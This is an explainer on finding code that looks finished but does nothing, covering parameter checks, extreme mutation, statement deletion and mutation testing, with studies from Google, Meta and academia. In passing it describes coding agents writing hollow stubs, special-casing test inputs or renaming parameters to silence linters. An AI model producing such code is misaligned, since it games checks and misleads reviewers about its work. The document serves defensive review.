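If two inputs that differ only in one parameter give different results, that parameter matters, but equal results leave some doubt however many pairs are tested. If changing the parameter alters the result in a share *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss the effect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep this chance at 5% or less, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which means 299 trials for *p* = 1%.

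| Share of trials in which the parameter matters | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing an effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When *p* is small, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by *p*. With the random inputs above, the weight would affect the result of a correct shipping function in 80% of trials, so two trials would be enough. A customs setting that affects one address in a hundred would require 299 trials.

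The 95% means that if the parameter affected the result in 1% of trials, the check would find an effect at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the parameter is dead. If a program had 20 parameters that each affected the result in 1% of trials, the check would still wrongly report about one of them as having no effect.

The share *p* also depends on how the reviewer picks the inputs. If a surcharge applies only above 30 kg, random weights from 1 to 30 will never trigger it. It is better to include values on both sides of each limit in the specification, such as 99 and 100 km. Code that special-cases test inputs is harder to detect, because a parameter that matters only for a few exact values will seem to have no effect in almost any random sample.

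The same method can expose programs that grade a model's answers but ignore part of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested graders for tool calls (structured requests from a model to another program) on 500 deliberately wrong answers. A grader that checked the tool's name and the required fields, but not the values in those fields, accepted 374 of the wrong answers. Adding a check on the values cut this to 187.

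### Side effects and randomness

A parameter can matter without changing the return value. A function that deletes old files might return `None` whether `dry_run` is true or false, but remove them only when `dry_run` is false. To detect such effects, the reviewer has to start each run from an identical copy of the files or database, then compare the resulting errors, messages and stored data.

Comparing every effect can hide a dead parameter. If the shipping function wrote its inputs to a log, every parameter would affect the log but not the price. The reviewer therefore has to choose the effects that are relevant to the specification. Running time usually isn't one of them. A larger distance makes the shipping function loop more times and take slightly longer, which could matter for security but not to a customer.

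A program that uses random values can give different results for the same input, which can make a dead parameter look as if it matters. Reviewers usually fix the seed, the number from which the program generates its random values, and run the same input twice. If the two results are identical, any difference after changing a parameter comes from that parameter. Timestamps and some calculations on graphics processors can still differ between identical runs, so reviewers may have to exclude them from the comparison or allow for small differences.

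Without a fixed seed, the reviewer has to compare averages, which takes far more runs. A standard approximation is 16(σ/δ)² runs per setting, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If test accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and changing the parameter shifts it by half a point, the reviewer needs 64 training runs per setting.

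### Parameters that are dead for a good reason

Programs often have several functions that accept the same inputs so that the same code can call any of them. If a shop's code passes a parcel's weight to every delivery company's pricing function, the function for a flat-rate company should ignore it. A callback, a function that a framework calls when an event occurs, also has to accept whatever the framework passes to it. Libraries sometimes keep a parameter that no longer has any effect so that existing calls still work.

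Linters allow for some of these cases. Astral's *unused-class-method-argument (ARG003)* exempts methods that the programmer has marked as overriding a parent class's method, because type checkers may complain if the override lacks one of the original's parameters. For other parameters left unused on purpose, Astral recommends starting the name with an underscore. An agent can add an underscore too, so it does not prove that the parameter should be unused.

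An exemption can also hide real faults. Functions that answer web requests in Django, a Python web framework, often receive a `request` they don't need. The Pylint add-on pylint-django therefore once turned off all unused-argument warnings for any function with a parameter of that name, including warnings about its other parameters. The project's *Ignore unused-argument warning for request arguments* describes the mistake and limits the exemption to `request` itself.

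*Are Multi-language Design Smells Fault-prone?* (2020) notes that developers of systems written in several programming languages often keep unused parameters because they aren't sure whether another component uses them.

The code alone doesn't show whether a dead parameter is a fault, so the reviewer has to compare each one with the specification. Under the shop's specification, express delivery doubles the price, so a dead `express` is a fault. If the specification had set one price for every parcel, the function could be correct even with all three parameters dead.

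### Settings that the program silently ignores

Programs also take inputs from configuration files, where a linter rarely helps. Suppose a researcher's file sets `lr: 0.1` for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The training program contains this line:

```python
rate = config.get("learning_rate", 0.001)
```

The program finds no setting called `learning_rate` and uses 0.001 without any warning. The body reads `config`, so the linter reports nothing. This can be especially harmful in research, where nobody knows the right result in advance. A researcher who compared five learning rates would find no real difference between them and might report that the learning rate doesn't matter.

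Published evidence on ignored settings comes mostly from ordinary software, and no study appears to count them in AI-written research code. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined bugs in the machine-learning frameworks Keras and TensorFlow. It classed 20.8% of the silent bugs as affecting the expected settings of a function or part of a model, including one that involved the learning rate. That category also includes settings that took a wrong value, so the share of bugs in which the framework ignored a setting may be smaller.

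*An Empirical Study of Configuration Mismatches in Linux* (2021) classified 53 of 80 mismatches as real problems, meaning the finished system would differ from what the configuration led users to expect. In 42 of the 53, users had to set an option that had no effect under certain conditions.

One setting can also cancel another. *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis* (Zhang, Piskac and colleagues, 2021) describes a user of the Apache web server who wanted to admit visitors from one country but block certain proxies there. The user configured Apache to apply the `deny` rules before the `allow` rules. The proxies matched both, so `allow` overrode `deny` and Apache let them in, just as it would have without the `deny` line.

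The tool ConfigX uses data-flow and control-flow analysis to find which settings disable or overwrite others, then checks configuration files against the resulting rules. It reported more than 2,200 ignored settings in 457 files for three server programs. Of 27 such problems that Apache users had posted on public forums, 70% had produced no message.

The settings in these cases would have had an effect in some other configurations. For example, the `deny` line would have worked if Apache had applied the rules in the other order. A test of one setting therefore has to use the rest of the configuration that the user will run.

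To check whether a training program uses its learning rate, the reviewer can do two short runs with the same seed, one with the chosen rate and one with a rate of zero. In ordinary training, a rate of zero should leave the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. If the weights change by the same amount in both runs, the program is not using the setting.

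## Removing function bodies to see whether a test notices

Removing function bodies, also called extreme mutation, depends on the project's tests, unlike the parameter check. If the tests still pass without a function's body, the function is pseudo-tested. It may be hollow, or it may do useful work that no test checks, so the reviewer has to find out why no test failed.

### The procedure

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, introduced the technique for Java methods (functions that belong to a class). Their tool works in four steps:

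1. Add logging to the program to record which functions run.
2. Run every test once and list the tests that run each function. Leave out any test that already fails.
3. Replace the body of one function. If the function returns nothing, the new body is empty. If it returns a number, a truth value or text, make two mutants that return different fixed values, such as 0 and 1, or true and false.
4. Run the listed tests on each mutant, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next function.

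Using two values matters because the tests might happen to expect one of them. A function is tested if the tests kill every mutant and pseudo-tested if every mutant survives. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* calls a function partly tested if only one of the two mutants survives, but Niedermayr and colleagues counted such functions as tested.

Their example is a calculator that starts at 0. A test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. This gives 100% coverage, but the test still passes if `add` is empty, because the total stays at 0, which is also even.

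A stub can count as partly tested, so a reviewer should look at partly tested functions too. Suppose `validate_payment` always returns `True`, and a test checks that it accepts a valid payment. The mutant that returns `False` fails this test, but the one that returns `True` is identical to the original and survives. Many tools also skip functions that are already empty or return a constant, because there is nothing to remove. That makes sense for measuring tests, but it leaves out the simplest hollow code, which is one reason to scan for stubs first.

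### Two mutants instead of 45

*Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) presents a free tool, also called Descartes, that adds extreme mutation to PIT, a popular mutation testing tool for Java. For one pseudo-tested method in the paper, Descartes made two mutants and PIT's ordinary operators made 45. Across 21 projects, the ordinary operators produced between 5.5 and 20 times as many mutants as Descartes. Descartes saved the most time on Spoon, a library for analysing Java code, where it took under two and a half hours and ordinary mutation took almost 57 hours.

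Removing whole function bodies gives less detailed results than making small changes to the code. In another of their examples, the tests killed every extreme mutant of a method but missed a small change to the value it used for a special case.

Extreme mutation can also find problems that ordinary mutation misses. PIT made 69 ordinary mutants of `load`, a method in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The tests killed all 69 because each mutant crashed the program. Removing the whole body caused no crash, and every test passed. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) found 63 pseudo-tested methods with a perfect ordinary mutation score, although 34 of them had only one or two mutants.

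### Rates in human-written code

The published rates come from Java projects, mostly from before coding agents were common. Niedermayr and colleagues studied 14 open-source projects and separated unit tests from system tests, which run large parts of a program at once. The *Comprehensive Study* repeated the experiment with another tool on 21 projects, leaving out trivial methods. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* examined one company's semiconductor-testing software, which had more than 11,000 unit tests. *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) used four well-known projects and 23 chosen at random.

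| Study | Pseudo-tested share of the methods analysed |
|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues, unit tests | 11.4% on average across 6 projects |
| Niedermayr and colleagues, system tests | 35.5% on average across 8 projects |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | 9% (2,540 of 28,808), from 1% to 46% by project |
| *Extreme mutation testing in practice* | 14% (291 of 2,041) |
| Maton and colleagues | 8% (578 of 7,163), including partly tested methods |

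The industrial study also cites a median of 10.1% from earlier work on 19 open-source projects, so about one method in ten is a reasonable baseline for projects with unit tests. System tests leave more survivors because they run many functions but often check only the final result. The rate also depends on the type of function. In the project with the 46% rate, 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods were in one class that adds descriptive data to medical images, and the tests never checked that data.

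These figures don't estimate how much of the code looked finished but did nothing, and no study appears to give a comparable rate for AI-written code. The closest evidence is about AI-written tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes tests by GPT-5.4 that still passed after `return 0` replaced the function's body.

Developers don't consider every survivor worth fixing. In the *Comprehensive Study*, the lead developers of three projects went through 101 pseudo-tested methods, spending about two minutes on each, and thought 30 deserved more testing. They wanted better tests for core features and widely used code. They were willing to leave out generated code, debugging messages, rarely used features and placeholder bodies that existed only to satisfy an interface.

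Niedermayr and colleagues rated functions that check whether an input is valid as low in severity because such functions seldom influence how a program runs. But the developers of AuthZForce, which handles access control, wanted these checks tested as accurately as possible. The developers' view suits a search for hollow code better, since an empty validation function causes no trouble until someone sends a bad input.

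### Three explanations of a survivor

The first possible explanation is that the function matters but no test checks what it does. Apache Commons IO has a class that should write the same data to two outputs. Its test checked only that the outputs matched, so it still passed when the writing function's body was removed and both outputs were empty. In Apache Commons Codec, a test called a comparison function on pairs of names but never checked the results. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair was wrong.

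The function may instead have an effect that the tests don't measure, such as writing a log, filling a cache or making the program faster. A method in the logic solver SAT4J ran in 68 tests, and every test gave the same result without it because the method only improved performance. The lead developer then added a harder test in which the improvement was visible. Of 25 pseudo-tested methods that *Extreme mutation testing in practice* examined closely, 14 had side effects that the tests ignored, such as logging. Another 8 had tests without assertions, and 3 had incomplete tests.

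Finally, the function may have no effect, as with a stub or a calculation whose result the program never needs. Apache Commons CLI, which reads command-line options, checks whether an option has a separator between its values before looking for one. Replacing this check with `return true` doesn't change the test results. If the option has no separator, the loop that follows finds none and does nothing, so the program works just as well without the check.

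### Comparing runs with and without the body

Looking at values inside the program can often show which of these explanations is right when a passing test can't. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) presents Reneri, a tool that runs the same tests with the original function and with the mutant. Just after each call to the function, Reneri records the return value, the arguments and the object the method belongs to. It then records the values available in the test itself and compares the two runs.

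They applied it to 312 surviving extreme mutants in 15 projects:

- In 83 cases (27%), a difference reached the test, but no assertion checked it.
- In 115 cases (37%), the values differed just after the call, but the difference disappeared before it reached the test.
- In 114 cases (37%), the tool found no difference at all.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that a function is hollow. In one project, four methods were meant to clean up text, but the only test that ran them used text that needed no cleaning. Functions that return true or false cause the same problem when every test produces the same answer. These functions accounted for 129 of the 312 survivors, and the tool found no difference in 65 of them.

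Reneri also doesn't compare files, logs or running times, so a function that only writes to a log can seem to do nothing. A reviewer has to record those effects separately, starting both runs from the same stored data, as in the parameter check. The results then suggest what to do next:

| What changes when the body is removed | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A result that the specification covers | The function matters, but the tests are too weak | Add an assertion, with the expected value taken from the specification |
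| Only logs, cached data or running time | The effect lies outside the tests | Measure that effect directly |
| A value that later code overwrites or ignores | The function may be redundant, or may matter only for other inputs | Look for an input that changes the final result |
| Nothing | The function may be hollow, or the inputs may not trigger its work | Try inputs for which the specification requires an effect |

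The last step is the most useful for finding hollow code. If a function is supposed to remove scripts from a web page, the reviewer can give it a page that contains one and check whether the script is gone.

Measuring the effect directly matters for caches and optimisations. A cache that never stores anything gives the same answers as a working one, so ordinary tests pass either way. A reviewer can tell them apart by requesting the same item twice and counting how often the program fetches it from the original source.

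### The shipping function counts as tested

Removing the shipping function's body doesn't reveal that the function returns 5 for every whole-number weight and distance. Test 1 expects 5, so it fails when the new body returns 0, 1 or nothing, and the function counts as tested.

Replacing the body with `return 5` would leave both tests passing. A tool could try this automatically by reusing a value the original function returned during the tests. But this can also happen with working code. If the function were correct and Test 1 expected 7, replacing the body with `return 7` would also leave both tests passing, because Test 2 accepts any positive number. The reviewer would still need to try other inputs.

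Deleting one statement at a time is more informative. For the hollow function, it gives these results:

| Deleted code | Result of `shipping_cost(1, 200)` | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `cost = 5` | An error, because `cost` has no value | Killed |
| The whole `for` loop | 5 | Survives |
| Only `cost += 0 * weight_kg` | 5 | Survives |
| `return cost` | `None` | Killed |

Without the loop, only `cost = 5` and `return cost` remain. A linter would now report all three parameters as unused, not just `express`.

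A surviving deletion can also have any of the three explanations. Suppose a correct version of the function doubles the price for express delivery, and Test 1 expects 7. Both tests still pass after the doubling is deleted, because Test 2 accepts both 20 and 40. Comparing the prices with and without the doubling shows that the line matters and that Test 2 is weak. The same comparison for the hollow loop shows that deleting it doesn't change the price for any whole-number weight and distance.

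### Why statement deletion must follow

The same gap appears in real projects. Maton and colleagues built PseudoSweep, a Java tool that removes whole method bodies as well as single statements or blocks. Among about 50,000 statements that the tests ran, they found 722 that were pseudo-tested. Of these, 350 (48%) were in methods that passed the body-removal check, so checking only whole bodies would have missed them. The researchers counted partly tested methods as pseudo-tested. Counting those methods as passing would have left the missed share the same or made it higher.

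One method in Apache Commons Codec turned names into codes for how they sound, mainly through a long series of text replacements. Of its 63 statements, 23 were pseudo-tested. PIT's default operators made only three mutants in the whole method because they don't remove calls that return a value, as these replacements do.

Maton and colleagues also inspected 119 of the 350 statements by hand. They set aside 27 because of tool errors, equivalent mutants or code not worth testing, such as logging. Of the other 92, 70 had no assertion that checked their effect, and the rest had missing tests, incomplete assertions or tests that accepted the wrong exception. As with whole functions, most surviving mutants were due to weak tests. None of these categories shows that the code was hollow.

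Another way to find statements that the tests run but don't check is to slice backwards from each assertion and flag the statements outside every slice. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) compares this with statement deletion on 30 Java classes. In one of its examples, a function builds a web-page element from an opening tag, some content and a closing tag, and the test checks only for the closing tag. Slicing doesn't flag the line that adds the content, because the final text depends on it, but the test still passes when that line is deleted.

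Across the 30 classes, deletion flagged 67 of 1,480 statements and slicing flagged 459. The code flagged by deletion had a median mutation score of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for slicing, so deletion was better at finding poorly tested code. Deletion was also faster, taking a median of 20 seconds per class compared with 273 for slicing.

Descartes and PseudoSweep work only on Java. *PyPseudo*, a student project at Allegheny College, brings both body removal and statement deletion to Python. Python functions often don't declare their return type, which makes it harder to choose suitable replacements.

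Body removal still makes sense as the first step, because it needs few mutants and one result can show that a whole function is unchecked. Statement deletion can then examine the functions whose body removal made a test fail. But if two statements do the same work, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the program needs one of them. Like coverage, statement deletion can't reveal the shipping function's missing rule for express delivery.

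An agent could also have written the function's whole body as one line:

```python
return 5 + 0 * weight_kg * (distance_km // 100)
```

The `return` is now the only statement that can be deleted, and Test 1 fails without it. Finding the useless multiplication requires either the parameter check or smaller changes inside the expression.

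## Running mutation testing on a change and sorting the survivors

Ordinary mutation testing can check the parts of an expression, which statement deletion can't, but it produces far more mutants. A reviewer therefore has to limit the run to the code under review and then work out why each survivor made no test fail.

### From a change to a list of survivors

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google runs mutation testing during code review. The same steps suit a change that a coding agent has made:

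1. Run the tests and record which of them run each line.
2. Select the lines that the change added or edited and that at least one test runs. Mutants on untested lines would all survive, and the coverage report already lists those lines.
3. Apply a mutation operator to each selected line.
4. Run each mutant against only the tests that run its line, and stop at the first failure.
5. Show survivors to the author and the reviewers.

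Google's system uses five operators, and one of them produces most of its mutants:

| Operator | Example | Share of Google's mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a statement or block | Delete `total += tax` | 68.0% |
| Insert a unary operator | `ready` to `not ready` | 18.5% |
| Replace a logical connector | `a and b` to `a or b` | 7.7% |
| Replace a comparison | `a > b` to `a >= b` | 4.0% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` to `a - b` | 1.8% |

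Other tools also change constants, return values and default settings.

Mutating only changed lines misses code that a change leaves unused. If an agent deletes the only call to a permission check, the check's own code stays the same and gets no mutants. Finding the unused check requires the earlier scan for unused code.

### Nine mutants of the shipping function

Here are the shipping function and its two tests again:

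```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, distance_km, express=False):
    cost = 5
    for _ in range(distance_km // 100):
        cost += 0 * weight_kg
    return cost

assert shipping_cost(1, 200) == 5           # Test 1
assert shipping_cost(3, 500, True) > 0      # Test 2
```

A tool with a typical set of operators could make these nine mutants:

| Change | Result of `shipping_cost(1, 200)` | Mutant |
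|---|---|---|
| `cost = 5` to `cost = 6` | 6 | Killed |
| `//` to `/` | An error, because `range` needs a whole number | Killed |
| `+=` to `=` | 0 | Killed |
| `0` to `1` | 7 | Killed |
| `return cost` to `return None` | `None` | Killed |
| `100` to `101` | 5 | Survives |
| `+=` to `-=` | 5 | Survives |
| `*` to `/` | 5.0 | Survives |
| `express=False` to `express=True` | 5 | Survives |

The tests kill five of the nine mutants, which gives a raw mutation score of 56%. Three of the four survivors are equivalent to the original function: the loop adds nothing however often it runs, subtracting zero is the same as adding it, and the function never reads `express`. The fourth, which changes `*` to `/`, is not equivalent because dividing zero by a weight of 0 kg raises an error. Without the three equivalent mutants, the score is five out of six, or 83%.

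The adjusted score also depends on which inputs are valid. If the shop accepts only parcels of at least 1 kg, no valid parcel causes the division error. Since Python also treats 5.0 and 5 as equal, all four survivors are then equivalent to the original, and the tests score 100% even though the function charges the same price for every parcel.

Leaving out equivalent mutants removes the evidence needed to find hollow code, though it makes sense when grading the tests. Suppose the function were correct and Test 1 expected 7. Changing `100` to `101` would then give 6, changing `+=` to `-=` would give 3, and making express delivery the default would give 14, so Test 1 would kill all three mutants. They survive here only because the code they change has no effect.

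One of the killed mutants reveals an error in the tests. Changing `0` to `1` produces the specified price for every standard delivery, but Test 1 kills this mutant because the test expects 5. A developer who repaired the loop would see Test 1 fail and might undo the repair. Since most tools draw attention only to survivors, a reviewer could easily miss this error. The expected values need checking against the specification before the mutation run, because a test with a wrong expected value can kill a mutant whose output is correct.

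### Deciding what a survivor means

A mutant can survive for the same three reasons as a removed function body. The reviewer can start by running both the mutant and the original on the random inputs from the parameter check. If their outputs differ on any input, the mutant is not equivalent to the original, and the tests need a case whose expected value comes from the specification.

Writing that case can expose a fault in the code as well as in the tests. Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* describes a security review of Arkis, a blockchain protocol. One surviving mutant commented out a line that copied a value from a user-supplied command. The reviewers investigated and found that the function trusted this value without checking how much money the user had transferred, which could have let an attacker drain the protocol's funds.

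If no input makes the two versions behave differently, the reviewer can check whether the specification requires them to. In the earlier example of changing `>` to `>=`, it doesn't, so that mutant is harmless. But the shop's specification requires a charge for each full 100 km, so changing `100` to `101` should lower the price of a standard 200 km delivery. If the price stays the same, the distance calculation is hollow.

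Several researchers have suggested uses for equivalent mutants. López, Kushik and Yevtushenko (2018) note that testers regard them as highly undesirable, although they could serve other purposes. Paolo Arcaini and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an equivalent mutant reveals a flaw in the original code whenever the mutant is better by some measure of quality, such as simplicity. Deleting the loop from the shipping function produces such a mutant, since the shorter version gives the same prices. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* counts a mutant as productive if it leads to an effective test, or if it is equivalent but analysing it improves the code, for instance by removing redundancy.

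These proposals concern redundant code in general, and some redundancy is deliberate. A cache makes a program faster without changing its output, and a second safety check may repeat the first on purpose. An equivalent mutant therefore doesn't prove that a line is useless, but it is a reason to check the line against the specification.

### Making the run affordable

The time a run takes is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time the tests take, and it grows quickly even in small projects. In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) ran the JavaScript tool StrykerJS on a 2,111-line library, and testing its 1,058 mutants took almost two hours. They left out another library because it would have taken about ten hours.

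Google has about two billion lines of code, so Petrović and colleagues mutate only the code in each change rather than compute a mutation score for all of it. In a sample of 5,000 changes, applying every mutation operator everywhere in the changed code would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Making at most one mutant per line cut this to 77, and also skipping code where mutants are rarely useful cut it to 7. If the relevant tests took two minutes and the mutants ran one after another, the run would shrink from 27 hours to 14 minutes.

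The rules for what to skip came from developers, who can mark each reported mutant as "Please fix" or "Not useful". At first they considered 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. After Google added more than a hundred rules, 89% of the mutants that received feedback were productive. The largest gains came from skipping logging, time limits and configuration flags. Only about 3% of reported mutants received feedback, so most developers' opinions are unknown.

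Facebook tried to avoid writing such rules by hand. Its tool Mutation Monkey, described in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), semi-automatically learned its mutation operators and the kinds of code in which to apply them.

Some of the rules Google's system uses to skip code during mutation testing would hide code that does nothing. The system skips cache lookups because removing one leaves the answers unchanged, so a cache that never stores anything would get no mutants either. Skipping configuration flags can hide a setting that has no effect. A reviewer of AI-written code may want to turn these rules off for the features that the specification names.

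Making one mutant per line is also riskier for hollow code. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of past bugs at Google, found that tests usually killed either all the mutants on a line or none of them, so one was usually enough to represent the rest. In the shipping function, however, the tests kill only two of the four mutants in the table for the line `cost += 0 * weight_kg`, so a mutant picked at random has an even chance of suggesting that the line is well tested.

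Deleting the line is a better first choice. Trail of Bits recommends trying large changes like this first and skipping the smaller ones on a line if the large one survives. In the shipping function, the deletion survives and directly reveals the problem. If a deletion makes a test fail, smaller changes to the line are still worth trying.

You can estimate a large project's mutation score from a random sample of its mutants. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), where *n* is the number of mutants sampled. With 400 mutants, that is about 5 percentage points, even if the full set contains a million. But a sample this small would probably include no mutants from a given hollow function, so sampling is better for estimating overall test quality than for reviewing a change.

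### Mutants written by language models

Fixed rules can't imitate every mistake. In one of Tip and colleagues' examples, a time zone library gave wrong results for negative offsets because the developer hadn't made them positive with `Math.abs`. Recreating that bug means removing or replacing a function call. StrykerJS can do this for only about 20 built-in functions, and adding a rule for every function would produce an overwhelming number of mutants.

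LLMorpheus, the tool that Tip and colleagues built, prompts a language model for realistic replacements instead. It replaces one piece of code at a time, such as a condition or a function's arguments, with the word "PLACEHOLDER". The prompt includes the surrounding code and the original piece, and the model generates three faulty alternatives. The tool discards duplicates and suggestions that aren't valid code, then runs the tests on the rest.

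On 13 JavaScript packages, LLMorpheus produced 6,712 mutants, of which 3,155 survived. StrykerJS produced 4,969, of which 1,956 survived. Two of the researchers inspected up to 50 survivors per package from each tool. They judged 20% of the sampled LLMorpheus survivors to be equivalent to the original code, compared with 1% for StrykerJS. The main experiment used CodeLlama 34B, now an old model, and newer models may produce fewer equivalent mutants.

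Meta uses models to write mutants for a particular worry. One example from Meta (2025) is a fault that would show messages to people who should not see them. Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe its tool ACH, which works in four steps:

1. A model receives a class (a unit of code that groups related functions), its tests and an example of a past fault. It writes a version of the class with similar faults.
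2. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and every existing test passes.
3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If not, the model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

In late 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes from Meta's apps and devices. It generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of those as not equivalent to the original code. ACH produced 571 tests that each caught a fault the existing tests had missed. Of these new tests, 49% added no line coverage, so a tool that aimed only for coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered 36% relevant, so they accepted many for other reasons, such as covering an awkward special case.

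Engineers at Meta review the tests but not the survivors. This saves a lot of work but would be a disadvantage when looking for hollow code. ACH's prompt describes the original class as correct, and each new test must pass on that class. On the shipping function, this procedure could add more tests that expect a price of 5.

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, go further by showing the model the tests that it has to get past. They used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The model received the problem, a correct solution and a few basic tests, and had to introduce a subtle bug that those tests would miss. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the bug was real. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got these results with a single attempt per problem:

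| How the mutants were made | Real faults that the basic tests missed: HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the tests | 88% | 79% |
| Same model without the tests | 12% | 23% |
| Fixed rules (the Python tool mutmut) | 4% | 6% |

Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the hidden tests. One of the researchers inspected them by hand and judged 49 to be real faults, 9 to be equivalent to the original code and 7 to depend on unclear wording in the problem. The true success rate was therefore higher than the table shows.

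GPT-5.1 Codex Mini was also faster than mutmut, taking 37 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval and 23 on MBPP, compared with 54 and 42 for mutmut. Seeing the tests matters less when the model can retry. With up to two retries and feedback from failed attempts, Gemini's success rate on HumanEval rose to 84% without the tests and 98% with them. All of these problems are short functions with only a few basic tests, and finding a gap in a large project's tests could be much harder.

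Mutants that a model designs to survive can't give a fair mutation score. They also serve a different purpose from the nine mutants above. A test-aware model might break the shipping function by adding a surcharge above 500 km. If that mutant survived, it would show that the tests are weak, but not that the weight has no effect. Small mechanical changes are better for finding code without effect, since they alter the existing calculation piece by piece. A reviewer can use fixed rules to make those changes and a model to look for requirements that no test covers.

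### Recognising equivalent mutants

Sorting survivors by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites a project that spent six person-months classifying 1,230 mutants, or roughly 50 minutes each.

The simplest automatic way to detect an equivalent mutant is to compile both it and the original. If the two compiled files are identical, the mutant is equivalent. In a C version of the shipping function, an optimising compiler can delete the hollow loop even after `100` becomes `101` or `+=` becomes `-=`, so this method would recognise both mutants as equivalent. It misses equivalent mutants that compile to different code.

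Shu and colleagues compared compilers with language models on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants from a public collection. They used half of the mutants for training and half for testing. The F1 scores below average the results for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, so a method can't score well by always giving the more common answer:

| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Best compiler comparison | 51% | 10% |
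| GPT-4, asked directly | 54% | 19% |
| GPT-4, with three worked examples | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after training on the task | 82% | 89% |
| Best small model, after training on the task | 87% | 92% |

The small models were UniXCoder for Java and CodeT5+ for C. Training on the task mattered far more than model size. UniXCoder needed only 0.04 seconds per Java mutant. The compiler results look worse than they would in a working project, because Shu and colleagues counted every mutant that failed to compile as a wrong answer.

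The trained models would probably also be less accurate on other code. The collection covers only 19 Java programs and 18 C programs, and a random split puts mutants of the same program in both the training and test sets. About 83% of the C mutants were equivalent, far above the 4% to 39% that earlier studies found in real development. The prompted models are old and include no recent reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current coding agent would sort survivors.

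In Foster and colleagues' tests, the detector's accuracy depended heavily on which mutants it had to judge. Of the mutants that their model, Llama 3.1 70B, called equivalent or was unsure about, 79% were equivalent, but it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. Many of the ones it missed differed from the original code only in a comment, which the detector tended to treat as accurate. In one case, the model that wrote the mutant had added a comment saying that a check on inactive users was missing, but had not changed any code.

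Once ACH removed added comments and discarded identical copies, the figures rose to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues don't credit the model for the increase, because most of the remaining mutants were either obviously different from the original code or obviously equivalent to it. A reviewer should likewise remove comments before asking a model whether a change has any effect.

A reviewer looking for hollow code should keep the detector's list of equivalent mutants and group them by function. Several equivalent mutants in one calculation are a good reason to read that calculation closely.

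### Do the scores track real faults?

Mutation testing is worth running only if tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs. In 2014, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that 73% were coupled to mutants from common mutation operators, meaning that the tests that reveal the fault also kill a mutant that the other tests miss.

In Google's study, Petrović and colleagues found a similar share. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs and generated all the mutants they could on the lines that each fix changed. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), at least one mutant survived the tests in the faulty version but failed a test in the fixed version. There were many chances for this to happen, because they generated almost 400,000 mutants, or more than 250 per bug. Reporting such a mutant earlier might have led a developer to write the missing test, though developers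 ignore some reports.

The bugs without a coupled mutant are more relevant to hollow code. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of them. A stronger or additional operator might have helped in 27 cases, but they could think of no suitable operator for the other 23, often because the fault lay in a configuration or a higher-level specification. They concluded that mutation testing helps to assess whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. The shipping function's missing express charge is the same kind of bug as those 23.

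Researchers disagree more about whether a higher score means better tests. Larger test suites tend to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because they contain more tests. In 2018, Mike Papadakis and three colleagues controlled for this by comparing suites of equal size on real faults in C and Java programs. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak, but the suites with the highest scores still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

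Holding test suite size constant may also hide part of the benefit, because developers usually kill a surviving mutant by adding a test. At Google, developers wrote more tests for files in which they had repeatedly seen mutants, and fewer of the later mutants in those files survived. This was not a randomised experiment, though Petrović and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, such as larger changes. The evidence is stronger for using survivors to decide what to test next than for comparing two projects by their mutation scores.

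Language models can generate mutants that more closely resemble real faults. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that shows a model similar bugs from past projects and trains it on mutants coupled to real faults. The paper reports a real-bug detection rate, which measures whether the tests that reveal a bug also kill its mutants. On 1,991 Java bugs, SMART's rate was 93%, compared with 58% for an earlier method that used a fixed set of example bugs and 32% for LLMorpheus, which was designed for JavaScript.

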